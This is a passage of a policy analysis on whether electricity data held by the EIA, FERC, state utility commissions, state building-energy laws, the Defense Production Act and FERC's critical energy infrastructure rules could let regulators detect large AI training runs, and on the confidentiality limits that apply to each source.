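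Data center owners could argue that a 1 MW site isn't a major consumer. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.8 GWh, roughly as much as 800 American homes. The EIA's main manufacturing survey is a good counterexample, because it has long been mandatory and includes plants that use less than that. The agency's survey of commercial buildings is voluntary, though, and Voltgrid News reports that the new form would be part of the commercial program. Owners may point to this in their comments, but making one survey voluntary does not limit the EIA's power to make another mandatory.

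The Act's purpose is a more important limit. The EIA can justify questions about servers, cooling and generators because they help explain electricity demand. It could probably justify asking what share of a site's electricity goes to AI for the same reason. It would be much harder to justify asking which model a company had trained or whether the training run had passed a legal threshold.

### Why another agency could not check one site

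The EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and to publish them only as aggregates. The law protects information that an agency collects under a promise of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency may use the information to describe or analyze groups without identifying the people or companies in them. The law excludes regulatory, law enforcement and other uses that affect an identifiable respondent, including release under the Freedom of Information Act.

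An AI regulator therefore could not ask the EIA whether a particular campus had used enough electricity for a large training run. The EPA and FERC could not use the campus's survey answers to investigate it either. An EIA employee who knowingly disclosed those answers to someone not entitled to them could face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

The law allows some disclosures. A company can consent to the release of its own answers. The EIA can also give answers to prosecutors if the company lied on the form and another statute makes the lie punishable. This exception gives companies a reason to answer truthfully, but prosecutors can't use it to investigate an illegal training run that a company reported accurately. Members of Congress can seek the data only for statistical purposes, which include checking how well the EIA runs its surveys.

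Outside researchers can apply for access too. PRIA's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* describes the EIA's data security agreements, which may require a background check, and gives an estimate of 20 applicants a year. An approved researcher might calculate how many sites used enough energy for 10^26 operations but could not tell a regulator which ones.

The restriction depends on the promise the EIA makes when it collects the data. On forms without the statistical promise, the EIA warns companies that other federal agencies may use their answers for regulation or law enforcement. In 1991 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the EIA had to give companies' confidential answers to the department's antitrust investigators. Congress passed the first version of the statistical confidentiality law in 2002. The EIA could in principle ask data centers some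 of the same questions on a form that permits regulatory use, but the law requires it to tell companies beforehand that their answers may be used that way. Companies would probably fight such a form much harder.

A regulator might also get the answers from the company. The confidentiality law restricts the agency that collects the data, and the company still has its meter readings, chip inventory and probably a copy of the completed form. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to obtain a paper company's own copies of its confidential census reports. Congress then protected companies' copies of census reports, but the 2018 law appears to have no equivalent clause. An AI regulator would still need its own legal power to demand the documents, perhaps under a state reporting law.

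### When one campus dominates the total

The EIA will publish totals, but in some places a total could reveal one site's electricity use. Suppose a state has one AI campus that uses 4,000 GWh a year, a second data center that uses 300 GWh, and several others that use 200 GWh between them. The published total would be 4,500 GWh. The second data center's owner could subtract its own 300 GWh and conclude that the campus used at most 4,200 GWh, which is only 5% above the campus's actual use.

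Statistical agencies often prevent this with a rule based on the largest respondents. In one version, an agency withholds a total if all the answers except the two largest add up to less than 10% of the largest. In this example, the remaining sites use 200 GWh and the cutoff is 400 GWh, so the agency would withhold the total. If the EIA applied such a rule, a new AI campus could cause it to withhold the whole state's figure. Readers might guess the reason, as they can with PJM's withheld figure for the Baltimore zone.

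National averages would be safer to publish and still useful. If the EIA published average power usage effectiveness by data center size, Epoch AI could check the overhead factors it assumes, although an annual average is usually somewhat lower than the overhead on the hottest day.

### Sales to data centers on Form EIA-861

Congress has also changed what utilities must report. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026 (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1 (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026), sending it to the president (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). He signed it into law on December 3 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

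商傳媒 reported that the act requires the EIA to change Form EIA-861, on which utilities report their annual sales, revenue and number of customers in each state, to cover computing sites. This fits a Senate fact sheet, cited by Edwards, that says utilities would have to separately report electricity sold to data centers. The change therefore most likely adds a sales category for each utility, not a public list of individual data centers.

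The EIA's ten electric power surveys collect data from companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Utilities currently include data centers in their commercial or industrial sales. The new data center category would give the EIA sales figures from utilities to compare with the owners' answers on Form EIA-872. If data centers in a state reported buying 20,000 GWh but utilities reported selling them 25,000 GWh, the EIA would know that some sites were missing or that the two groups had used different definitions.

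The sales data could be much more useful than the survey for studying a single site, because the EIA normally publishes Form EIA-861 data by utility. A small rural cooperative might have only one data center customer. If it reported annual data center sales of 876 GWh, the site would have drawn an average of 100 MW from the grid and used enough energy for six training runs of 10^26 operations in the starting case. The EIA might decide to keep such a figure confidential.

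The sales data would also let an overseer rule out some utilities. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 28 GWh even in the most efficient case calculated earlier. If a utility sold less than that to data centers in a year, nobody could have completed the whole run that year at sites using only its electricity. But the sales data would omit power that data centers generated themselves, so the overseer would still need air permits or generator filings. In states such as Texas, where customers can buy from competing retailers, the overseer would also have to combine figures from the companies that sell the power and those that deliver it.

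### The European Union's data center database

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires reporting from data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power, except those used only for defense or civil protection. A 2024 regulation specifies what the owners must report. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May for the previous calendar year.

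Owners report more about computing than US utilities normally know:

| What the owner reports | Use in estimating computing |
|---|---|
| Power demand of the installed computing equipment | Limits the number of chips the site can run |
| Total energy and computing equipment's energy | Gives the overhead factor and the average computing load |
| Server capacity | Poor for AI sites, because the benchmark was designed mainly for ordinary processors |
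| Incoming and outgoing data traffic | May help separate busy cloud sites from training sites, but not reliably |
| Renewable energy generated on site | Reveals some behind-the-meter power |

The report also includes the site's name, owner, operator, location, type, water use and waste heat. The total energy figure should include power the site generates itself, which would remove one of the biggest errors in estimates based on utility meters. But none of the items identifies the AI developer using the chips or separates training from inference.

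The reporting threshold fits the EU's AI law less well than the EIA's fits American AI laws. In the starting case, a site with 500 kW of computing equipment would need about two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations. With newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic, it would need only about six months. A developer could therefore train a model just above the AI law's computing threshold at a site too small to report, although most developers would use a larger site to finish sooner.

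The directive requires countries to make owners publish the information unless trade secret or confidentiality law protects it. The 2024 regulation, however, keeps the reports on individual sites in the European database confidential and publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The public can therefore use the database to find how much electricity a country's reporting data centers use in total, but not how much a particular campus uses.

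Countries and the European Commission can see the individual reports, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. Unlike the American law, the regulation does not limit the reports to statistical use, so the AI Office has a better argument for access than an American AI regulator would. The regulation still requires confidentiality, and the data were collected for energy policy, so the AI Office might need a clearer legal basis before using them to investigate a developer.

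The bigger problem so far has been getting owners to report. The Commission's first technical report on the scheme, published in 2025, estimated that only a little over a third of the covered data centers had reported. Countries had until October 2025 to write the directive into national law, so many owners probably faced no penalty in the first round. Because most covered sites were missing from the database, an overseer could not have treated a site's absence as evidence that it was too small to report.

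## Which other authorities can compel facility-level records

The EIA can require a data center to answer its questions, but it plans to collect the answers under a law that allows them to be used only for statistics. FERC, state utility commissions, some state energy agencies and the president can also compel records, without promising to use them only for statistics. Most of these powers are aimed at companies that sell electricity, and Congress and the states created all of them for purposes other than overseeing AI.

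### FERC's four powers

FERC gets its information from the electricity industry mainly under four sections of the Federal Power Act.

| Section | Whom it binds | What FERC can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Public utilities, and in part the companies that control them | Access to all accounts and records; copies of maps, contracts and engineers' reports | Staff must keep what they learn secret unless the commissioners or a court direct otherwise |
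| 304 | Public utilities | Regular or special reports, under oath if FERC wishes | The report must help FERC administer the Act |
| 307 | Any person or company | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | The material must be relevant to an investigation under the Act |
| 311 | Anyone who generates, transmits, distributes or sells electricity | Ownership, capacity, output and sales contracts | The purpose must be to advise Congress on legislation |

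Section 301 is the simplest to use. The U.S. Code gives FERC access to a public utility's records "at all times", so FERC could ask Dominion for a data center's supply contract, ramp schedule and meter readings without opening a case. But the Act's definition of a public utility excludes federal and city-owned utilities and many cooperatives. FERC could not use section 301 to get the records on Colossus 1 from Memphis's city utility, or to get records from most Texas utilities.

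A data center operator is not normally a public utility either, although some technology companies own one. FERC authorized Google Energy, a Google subsidiary, to sell wholesale power in 2010. Under *16 U.S.C. § 825*, FERC can examine the books of a company that controls a public utility, but only where they relate to the utility's business. If Google Energy supplied a Google data center, FERC could probably see the record of the sale, but it would have no right to a list of the data center's chips. *Commission access to books and records*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also covers a utility's parent and sister companies, but only for records relevant to the utility's costs.

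FERC can use Section 307 to get records from data centers themselves. According to the U.S. Code, it can investigate "any person, electric utility, transmitting utility, or other entity" to find violations, prepare rules or advise Congress. After the July 2024 disturbance in Northern Virginia, for example, FERC could have subpoenaed the event logs of the data centers that dropped off the grid. It would have had a much weaker argument for demanding their training records, because those would not help explain why the backup systems switched on.

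Congress wrote section 311 for fact-finding. It covers electricity "however produced" and applies to companies "whether or not otherwise subject to the jurisdiction" of FERC. It also directs FERC to keep current information on who owns generating facilities, their capacity and output, and utilities' contracts with commercial and industrial customers. FERC could therefore ask Memphis's utility about its contract with xAI, or ask xAI about its turbines. The section doesn't mention what customers do with the power.

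FERC already cites section 311 as part of its authority for Form 714, on which utilities, including some that FERC doesn't otherwise regulate, report hourly demand for whole planning areas. The data are public. If a utility with 300 MW of demand gained a 200 MW campus, an analyst could track the campus's demand roughly hour by hour, but couldn't distinguish the same campus in a large utility's total.

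A new survey of data centers under section 311 would probably need OMB's approval, because the Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. FERC could normally question fewer than ten companies without that approval.

Section 307 of the Federal Power Act allows FERC to publish the results of an investigation or give them to state commissions. The Act defines a state commission as the body that regulates retail electricity rates, so a state AI office would not qualify. FERC's commissioners could vote to let staff share records from a section 301 inspection with another agency, subject to federal law on trade secrets, but an AI regulator could only request such a vote.

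### The federal-state line after June 2026

A data center that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer, and states regulate retail service. Section 201 limits federal regulation to matters "which are not subject to regulation by the States", according to the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Electric Utility Companies Engaged in Interstate Commerce*. This prevents FERC from setting the data center's rate, but it is less of an obstacle to FERC reading the data center's contract with the utility, because section 301 covers all of a public utility's records and makes no exception for retail ones.

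On October 23, 2025, the energy secretary released a proposal directing FERC to consider reforms to how large loads connect to the transmission system, according to FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). The proposal would have put FERC in charge of the terms on which loads above 20 MW connect. FERC could then have required the same information from every applicant in the areas it regulates. Nearly 200 organizations and companies commented, according to the energy research group RMI, and state regulators were among the opponents.

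On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules deal adequately with large loads or to propose changes, as the National Law Review explains. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC expressly declined to claim any new jurisdiction over large-load interconnection and relied on its existing authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that the orders did not intrude on the states' authority over retail sales.

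The division between federal and state authority therefore did not change, but FERC may now be able to obtain more information about large loads. A grid operator that studies a large load has to know its size, location and timing. Because the six grid operators are public utilities under the Act, FERC can inspect their files under section 301, even when the customer's own contract falls under state jurisdiction.

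The files may differ a good deal between regions. According to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), the orders explain what FERC expects but do not impose a single national tariff. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* notes that they also place no requirements on utilities outside the grid operators' regions. The orders therefore leave out most of the Southeast and much of the West, and ERCOT is not one of the six grid operators they cover.

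FERC has a stronger claim when a data center connects beside a power plant. In a December 2025 order on such sites in PJM, it found that it keeps exclusive jurisdiction over interconnection and transmission service even if a data center is behind the connection point, according to Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. States keep control of retail sales, rate design and the siting of generators. JD Supra's *FERC's New Order on Data Center Co-Location* reports that FERC also directed PJM to make its load forecasting more transparent.

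Power plants' connection agreements sometimes become public because the grid operator has to file them with FERC. An amendment filed in 2024 proposed raising the load beside Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, where Amazon was developing a data center, from 300 to 480 MW. FERC rejected it, but anyone could read the location and both figures in the filing.

### State utility commissions

A state commission has to decide whether a utility's costs and rates are reasonable, so state law gives it wide access to the utility's files. In California, section 314 of the Public Utilities Code lets the commission inspect a utility's books and documents at any time and question its officers under oath. Section 582 requires the utility to hand over copies of contracts, maps and engineers' reports on request. The commission could use these powers to get the supply contract and hourly meter readings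 for a data center served by Pacific Gas and Electric.

Commissions more often get site-level data during a case. When a utility asks to charge other customers for a new substation, the commission's staff can send written questions, called data requests, about the customer that needs the substation. The answers may give the data center's expected demand and start date. If the utility needs approval for a special contract, it must also submit the contract's capacity, term and minimum payments. The public version is usually redacted, but the commission and parties that sign a confidentiality agreement can see the full version.

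Audits produce figures for actual use. Large customers normally pay a charge based on their highest demand each month, so an auditor checking the bills will see those peaks. A site whose peak never exceeded 20 MW in six months can't have used more than about 88 GWh of grid power. Performing 10^26 operations takes 139 GWh in the starting case used earlier, but only 28 GWh with the newest chips and 8-bit arithmetic, so the auditor would need to know the chip to rule the site out.

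A utility commission has a harder time getting records from a data center than from a utility. The utility accepts the commission's supervision in return for its monopoly, but the data center is only a customer. If the data center's owner joins a case as a party, it has to answer relevant questions, but it can often stay out and let the utility argue for it. The commission can subpoena an owner that stays out, but the owner can object that the records have no bearing on electricity rates. The utility can't provide a chip count instead, because it doesn't have one.

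The utility's tariff could close some of these gaps. A commission could approve a rule requiring every customer above 50 MW to report its on-site generation and the share of its power that goes to computing, as a condition of service. The utility needs both figures to plan its grid, so the condition would be easy to defend. A requirement to name the models the customer trains would be much harder to connect to electric service.

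Federal law also entitles state commissions to see the books of a utility's parent and affiliates, with protection for trade secrets, and leaves any broader state powers in place (U.S. Code, 2014). This helps commissions when the same corporate group owns the utility and the plants that supply a data center, but it seldom gives them access to the AI developer's records, because the developer usually has no ownership tie to the utility.

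Whether a commission can pass records to an AI regulator depends on state law. Section 583 of California's code makes it a crime for commission staff to release a utility's confidential information without authorization. But California's public-records law lets one agency give confidential material to another that agrees to protect it, and the second agency may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law. The state's attorney general, who enforces Senate Bill 53, could probably receive a data center's records this way. The attorney general can also issue investigative subpoenas, subject to constitutional limits on searches.

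Neither method covers city-owned utilities, which California's commission mostly does not regulate. Santa Clara's city utility supplies dozens of data centers in Silicon Valley, and the attorney general would have to seek the utility's records on them from the city.

### State reporting laws

Senate Bill 6 in Texas produces site-level records before a large load connects. Some of the most useful state laws for tracking energy use after connection were written to encourage efficiency in large buildings in general. California, Colorado and Washington require owners of these buildings to report their energy use. The table compares these laws with the Texas registration rule for cryptocurrency mines.

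| State | Threshold | What the owner reports | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Buildings over 50,000 square feet | Energy use, floor area and type of building, every year | Published by building |
| Colorado | Buildings of 50,000 square feet or more | Energy use, floor area and type of building, every year | Published by building |
| Washington | Commercial buildings over 50,000 square feet, phased in by size | Energy use per square foot and an energy management plan, every five years | On request, subject to exemptions |
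| Texas | Cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW that can interrupt a tenth of their load | Location, ownership and electricity demand, every year | On request, subject to exemptions |

An AI data center would stand out in the California or Colorado data. A 400,000-square-foot building that averaged 100 MW would use 876 GWh a year, or 2,190 kWh per square foot, more than a hundred times the figure for a typical office. An analyst who had only energy use per square foot could multiply it by the floor area to get the total.

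A threshold in square feet also captures most buildings that could quickly complete a training run of 10^26 operations. At the same density, a 50,000-square-foot building would draw 12.5 MW and need about 15 months for such a run in the starting case, or about three months with the newest chips and 8-bit arithmetic.

These laws count fuel as well as electricity. If a data center burns gas in its own turbines, the gas should appear in the building's total. Gas burned in turbines on a separate property, like xAI's plant in Southaven, could be left out. The three building laws also exempt buildings used mainly for manufacturing or industry, and an owner might argue that an AI data center is one.

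Any AI regulator can use the published figures without permission, but like the results of the EIA's planned survey, they arrive late and cover a whole year. An annual total of 900 GWh could reflect one large training run followed by months of serving users, or no large training run at all.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 is the broadest information-gathering power discussed here. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person when needed to administer the Act. It also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes these studies as a way to spot declines in domestic manufacturing. A person who willfully refuses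 to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

President Biden relied on this Act in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups:

- companies developing the most powerful AI models, on their training, security and safety tests
- anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, on its existence, location and total computing power

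The second duty would have provided information that electricity records can only suggest. It applied to machines in a single data center with fast network links and a combined theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that peak with H100 chips and 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 accelerators and, assuming the same overhead as before, a site of about 200 MW. Counting 8-bit operations instead reduces the site's power to about 100 MW, and using newer chips as well reduces it to about 50 MW. The order did not specify the number format, so a company near the threshold would have had to decide which peak speed to use.

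Commerce began requiring reports by January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, so a later president could issue a similar order as long as the section remained in force.

That condition has become hard to rely on. Most of the Act's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025 (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*). The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the few sections that do not expire. Congress revived the lapsed powers that November until January 30, 2026. A defense bill then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026 update of the same report). A stopgap spending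 law, which the president signed in early September (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), moved it again, to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026).

On December 5, 2026, the power was therefore still in force, with six days left. Government funding expires on the same day as the power. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap and that senators expected one lasting until February or March. That bill could extend the Act, as the last stopgap did, but only if Congress includes the extension.

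A longer renewal is pending in the House. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act's expiring powers until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The bill would also let the president give government contracts priority only in declared emergencies, a change that does not affect section 705.

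Even with the Act in force, a new reporting order might face a challenge in court. A one-time survey of the location and size of the country's computing clusters resembles an ordinary study of industrial capacity, but quarterly reports on safety tests look more like product regulation. A company could argue that Congress did not authorize such regulation in a law about defense production.

Section 705 also bars the government from publishing or disclosing a company's answers if the company requests confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. Commerce could use the reports for its own study, but a state AI office would probably need that presidential determination to see them.

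### Separating training from inference

None of the electricity laws described so far requires a site to report how much of its energy goes to training. In a June 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov proposes that Congress direct and fund the EIA to run a mandatory survey in which AI data centers report training and inference separately, along with on-site generation, cooling and computing equipment. She wants the survey required by law because the EIA's own plan for a mandatory survey could change with the agency's leadership or budget.

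Maksimov gives two main reasons for the split. Grid operators who know to expect sudden swings in power demand from training can hold the right amount of power in reserve. Too little reserve risks blackouts, and too much wastes fuel and money. Researchers also need the figures to study efficiency. Estimates of the energy for one chatbot query range from 0.24 to about 3 watt-hours, partly because they rest on different assumptions about the model, the chips and the length of the query.

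The split would also help with oversight of training, though that is not one of her reasons. Suppose a 100 MW site uses 700 GWh in a year. That is enough for five runs of 10^26 operations in the starting case, so the total alone can't rule out a run of that size. If the owner reports that 2% went to training, the training energy was 14 GWh, too little for one run even in the most efficient case. If the share was 20%, or 140 GWh, the site could have completed one.

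Companies object that such details are proprietary. Competitors might infer from a rise in training energy that a new model is coming. Maksimov answers that the EIA can anonymize and aggregate the data before publishing them. This addresses the companies' concern but removes the site-level figure an AI regulator would want. Congress could let a named regulator see the individual answers, although companies would then have more reason to resist the survey.

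The engineering argument for the split is also weaker than it first appears, because a grid operator needs to know how fast a site's demand changes, whatever the cause, and can ask for that directly. NERC's draft standard would accept a description of how the load behaves instead of what it is used for. This objection applies less to the efficiency argument, because researchers can't calculate energy per query without knowing how much of the site was answering queries.

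The two categories would be difficult to define. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers, and the developer adjusts the model using scores for those answers. Producing the answers is technically inference, but California counts reinforcement learning toward a model's training total. A company that classified its energy by type of computation could report much of a training run as inference. The survey would need to define training by purpose, so that everything done to improve a model counts.

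The EIA would also struggle to check the answers, because a utility meter can't separate the two uses. The best evidence would be the operator's logs of which jobs ran on which machines, but the EIA's right to copy energy records might not cover these logs, since an operator could argue that they aren't energy records.

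## FERC's rules on critical energy infrastructure information

FERC already has records of the expected electricity demand of individual large sites, in the computer models of the transmission grid that utilities send it every year. The public lost open access to these models in October 2001. FERC treats them as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), which is engineering detail that could help someone attack the energy system, but people with a good enough reason can still get the models.

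### From September 11 to the 2015 law

A month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, FERC began removing documents from its website and public reading room. Staff started with every oversized sheet, since these were usually maps and diagrams, then removed other records about dams, gas pipelines and power lines. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) puts the number of documents affected in the tens of thousands and acknowledges that some turned out not to be sensitive.

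Anyone who wanted a removed document had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. That Act doesn't let an agency favor requesters with better reasons or restrict what they do with a document, so FERC had to either withhold a document or release it to everyone. In 2003 FERC created a separate procedure that lets an official, the CEII Coordinator, release a document to one person under conditions. By then FERC had received 212 requests for the removed documents. Only two requesters had filed timely appeals, and both wanted Form 715, which contains the grid models.

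Congress strengthened the protection in 2015 by adding section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The section exempts designated information from the Freedom of Information Act and bars state and local authorities from releasing it under their own public-records laws. The law followed a campaign by Jon Wellinghoff, a former FERC chairman, to publicize the grid's vulnerability to sabotage. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* calls the law's CEII provisions both a vindication and a rebuke of that campaign.

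### What counts as CEII

FERC's regulation, 18 CFR 388.113, contains two overlapping definitions. The older one covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed critical infrastructure. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), the information must also meet four conditions:

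- It gives details about producing, generating, transporting, transmitting or distributing energy.
- It could help someone plan an attack on critical infrastructure.
- The Freedom of Information Act does not require its disclosure.
- It does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

Under the first condition, infrastructure is "critical" if its loss would harm security, economic security, or public health or safety. The condition doesn't mention energy consumption, but it isn't limited to energy facilities, so a very large data center might meet it.

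The newer definition, from the 2015 law, covers information "related to" critical parts of the high-voltage grid, even if it is not engineering detail. But it applies only to information that a federal agency has produced or received and that FERC or the Energy Department has designated.

FERC explained in its 2016 order on the current rules, *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003*, that a facility's name or location is normally not CEII. But a company can ask FERC to protect one that isn't publicly known, such as where a utility stores a spare transformer. A utility might try the same argument for an unannounced data center. It would have to explain why the location was not public, which would be difficult once satellite images showed the construction.

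The 2016 order also says that information a company has never submitted to FERC is not CEII under FERC's rules, even if the company calls it that. A utility that has never submitted a data center's supply contract to FERC would therefore need a legal basis other than CEII to withhold it from a state commission.

### What a Form 715 model shows

Utilities that operate a network of lines at 100 kV or above must file Form 715 by April 1 each year. Its main component is a set of power-flow models. Each model calculates how electricity would move through the grid at a single moment, given the output of every generator and the demand at every connection point (bus). FERC's *Report Instructions* suggest forecasts for one, two, five and ten years ahead at the summer and winter peaks, and one for a period of light demand. The utility also files a key to the bus names, along with maps showing its substations.

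These models show demand at each bus, which PJM's published forecast combines into zone totals. Suppose the models filed in April 2027 show a bus with no demand in summer 2028, 150 MW in 2029 and 600 MW in 2032. If the winter and light-demand figures are almost as high as the summer ones, the customer is probably a data center or a large factory, because demand from homes varies much more. An analyst could use the key and the maps to locate the substation, then look for a construction site nearby.

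Under the starting assumptions used earlier, a data center there could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days at 150 MW or about 10 days at 600 MW. If the next year's filing put the 2029 demand at 50 MW instead of 150 MW, the project would probably be late or smaller than planned.

The models contain forecasts of demand at one moment, not meter readings of energy use over a month. A planner may enter the full contracted capacity or a lower figure. Shared connections and on-site turbines can distort the figure for a single site, as they do with meter readings. The model also does not have to name the AI developer.

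FERC withholds the models because an attacker could use them to find the few pieces of equipment whose loss would cause the most damage. Planners remove one line or transformer from the model, recalculate the flows and check whether the remaining lines overload. An attacker could repeat the same test across the grid. Utilities also describe known weak points in a later part of the form. The flow calculation needs a demand figure for every bus, so a data center's expected demand is in a protected file, although that figure alone would reveal little about the grid's weaknesses.

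### Security, trade secrets and total power use

A utility may refuse to release data center records to protect the grid, its customer's business or both, but the CEII rule applies only to the first reason.

| Information | Example | Does the CEII rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detail useful to an attacker | A diagram of the lines and switches that supply a campus | Yes, if FERC has the document and the rule's other conditions are met |
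| A customer's commercial secret | The price of power, or the name of a future tenant | No, though trade secret law or a contract may protect it |
| A site's total power use | 876 GWh in a year | Generally not on its own |

A single document can contain both security details and trade secrets. The Energy Department's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), defines confidential business information separately from CEII. Under FERC's regulation, the CEII procedure does not require the release of proprietary information, so a requester who satisfies FERC's security concerns could still receive a document with the customer's name blacked out.

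A utility would have a weak argument for calling a site's annual total CEII, because the total shows that the site is large, which is already visible from the road, but not which equipment to attack. It would have a stronger argument for the demand figures in a Form 715 model. The 2015 law requires FERC to separate protected information from the rest where feasible, but also to protect anything that could reasonably lead to its disclosure. If FERC released the figure for one bus at a time, requesters could combine the answers and rebuild part of the model.

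### Who can get the models

The procedure depends on who is asking.

| Requester | What the requester provides |
|---|---|
| Owner or operator of the facility | No statement of need, for information about its own facility |
| Federal employee | A signed agreement that the agency will protect the information |
| Nearby landowner | Proof of a property interest, for detailed route maps of a project |
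| Participant in a FERC case | A request to the company that filed the document, with a signed protective agreement |
| Anyone else | A written request to the CEII Coordinator, a statement of need and a signed nondisclosure agreement |

The statement of need must explain how much the requester's work depends on the information, why the work can't be done without it, whether other information would work instead, and how long the requester needs it. The Coordinator weighs that need against the sensitivity of the document. The company that submitted the document gets at least five business days to comment, and at least five more days' notice if FERC decides to release it.

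Under the nondisclosure agreement, the recipient may use the information only for the stated purpose and discuss it only with other authorized recipients. FERC can audit the recipient and demand the documents back. If FERC denies a request, the requester has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's general counsel and can then go to a federal district court, where the judge examines the documents in private.

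Under the regulation, the Coordinator must try to meet the Freedom of Information Act's deadlines. Public interest groups told FERC in 2016 that access to Form 715 data often took four to six months. FERC said the time limit was not binding and declined to add a firmer one.

A federal AI regulator would probably qualify. Its staff would not have to file the full statement of need, and a FERC division director could approve the request. In 2024, for example, Commerce Department officials collecting reports on computing clusters could have requested the models and used them to look for unreported clusters. They would have had to show that this was part of their job, and FERC could still have refused. Congress has a stronger position because section 215A does not allow FERC to withhold information from congressional committees or the head of the Government Accountability Office.

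A state AI office would have a harder time getting CEII. FERC can share CEII with state authorities on its own initiative, but the 2016 order describes this as a way to help people protect energy infrastructure, so the office would more likely have to file an ordinary request. Its purpose would not automatically disqualify it, since FERC rejected proposals to give grid information only to people working on reliability, safety or security. But the office could not show the grid model to the AI developer it was investigating unless FERC also authorized the developer to see it.

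An academic could also qualify. In 2016 utility trade associations wanted FERC to turn academics away and send them to the companies that owned the information, but FERC refused. A researcher studying AI would need to explain why public sources were not enough, perhaps by noting that Epoch AI generally leaves out American sites below 100 MW. FERC does not treat an analysis as CEII just because it uses CEII, so the researcher could probably publish the number of large sites planned in a region, but a map with the expected demand at each substation would disclose too much of the model.

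### Is the secrecy justified?

When FERC wrote its first CEII rules, press and library groups argued that the records would be little use to terrorists. The American Library Association cited an estimate that insiders carry out 70% of attacks on infrastructure. Press groups said that reporters had used such records to expose pipeline hazards. FERC answered that it would not wait for proof that an attack was likely, and cited reports that people overseas had been studying American power and gas facilities online.

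The Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners (2026), a group of grid operators and utilities, make the current case for secrecy in a June 2026 petition. They cite a 2022 hack of the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy that exposed transmission data and model files, and warn that AI tools could combine many small disclosures that are each harmless alone. The hack is good evidence that thieves can steal these models, but they stole them from a contractor, so it better supports requiring recipients to improve their security than withholding the models from an AI regulator.

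Critics say that companies label too much information as CEII. In 2016 the power trader Powerex warned FERC about this, and WIRAB asked for clearer criteria to prevent it. FERC declined to write more detailed criteria, but it also rejected the trade associations' proposal to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards was CEII. It said that such a presumption could protect all infrastructure information "whether critical or not".

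FERC's procedure makes it easy for companies to label too much information as CEII. A company must justify its claim and file a redacted public version where practicable, but FERC then keeps the labeled part secret without deciding whether it qualifies. FERC normally decides only when someone requests the document or when FERC itself is considering releasing it. In 2016 it was receiving more than 7,000 CEII documents and about 200 requests a year, so it probably never reviewed most of the labels. The Hydropower Reform Coalition, which represents river conservation groups, asked for a way to challenge a label as soon as a company files the document. FERC replied that anyone could submit an ordinary request.

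The law's five-year limit on designations does little to correct this, because even after a designation expires, FERC keeps the document secret until the Coordinator decides to remove its protected status. An overseer therefore can't expect the models from 2021 to have become public in 2026.

FERC has occasionally opened a whole category of data to the public. In 2016 it decided that measurements of currents caused by solar storms should typically not be confidential, because researchers needed the data. It could do the same for the total demand of large data centers if it concluded that the figures would not help an attacker.

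### Parallel rules and the 2026 petition

The Federal Register's *Critical Electric Infrastructure Information* (2018) contains the Energy Department's proposal for its own CEII procedures, which are now in force and use FERC's criteria. NERC has separate confidentiality rules. A record that FERC staff only view in NERC's databases can't become CEII. If they download it, FERC keeps it secret and decides whether it is CEII when someone requests it. NERC's proposed data center standards would produce site models, most of which would stay with grid planners, outside FERC's CEII rule.

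Grid operators also have their own systems for controlling access to grid information. ISO New England's *FERC Form No. 715 Reports* web page lets outsiders apply to the operator for access to its models. ERCOT has its own category of sensitive information, which includes information it creates, and it can withhold the riskiest material even from companies in its market.

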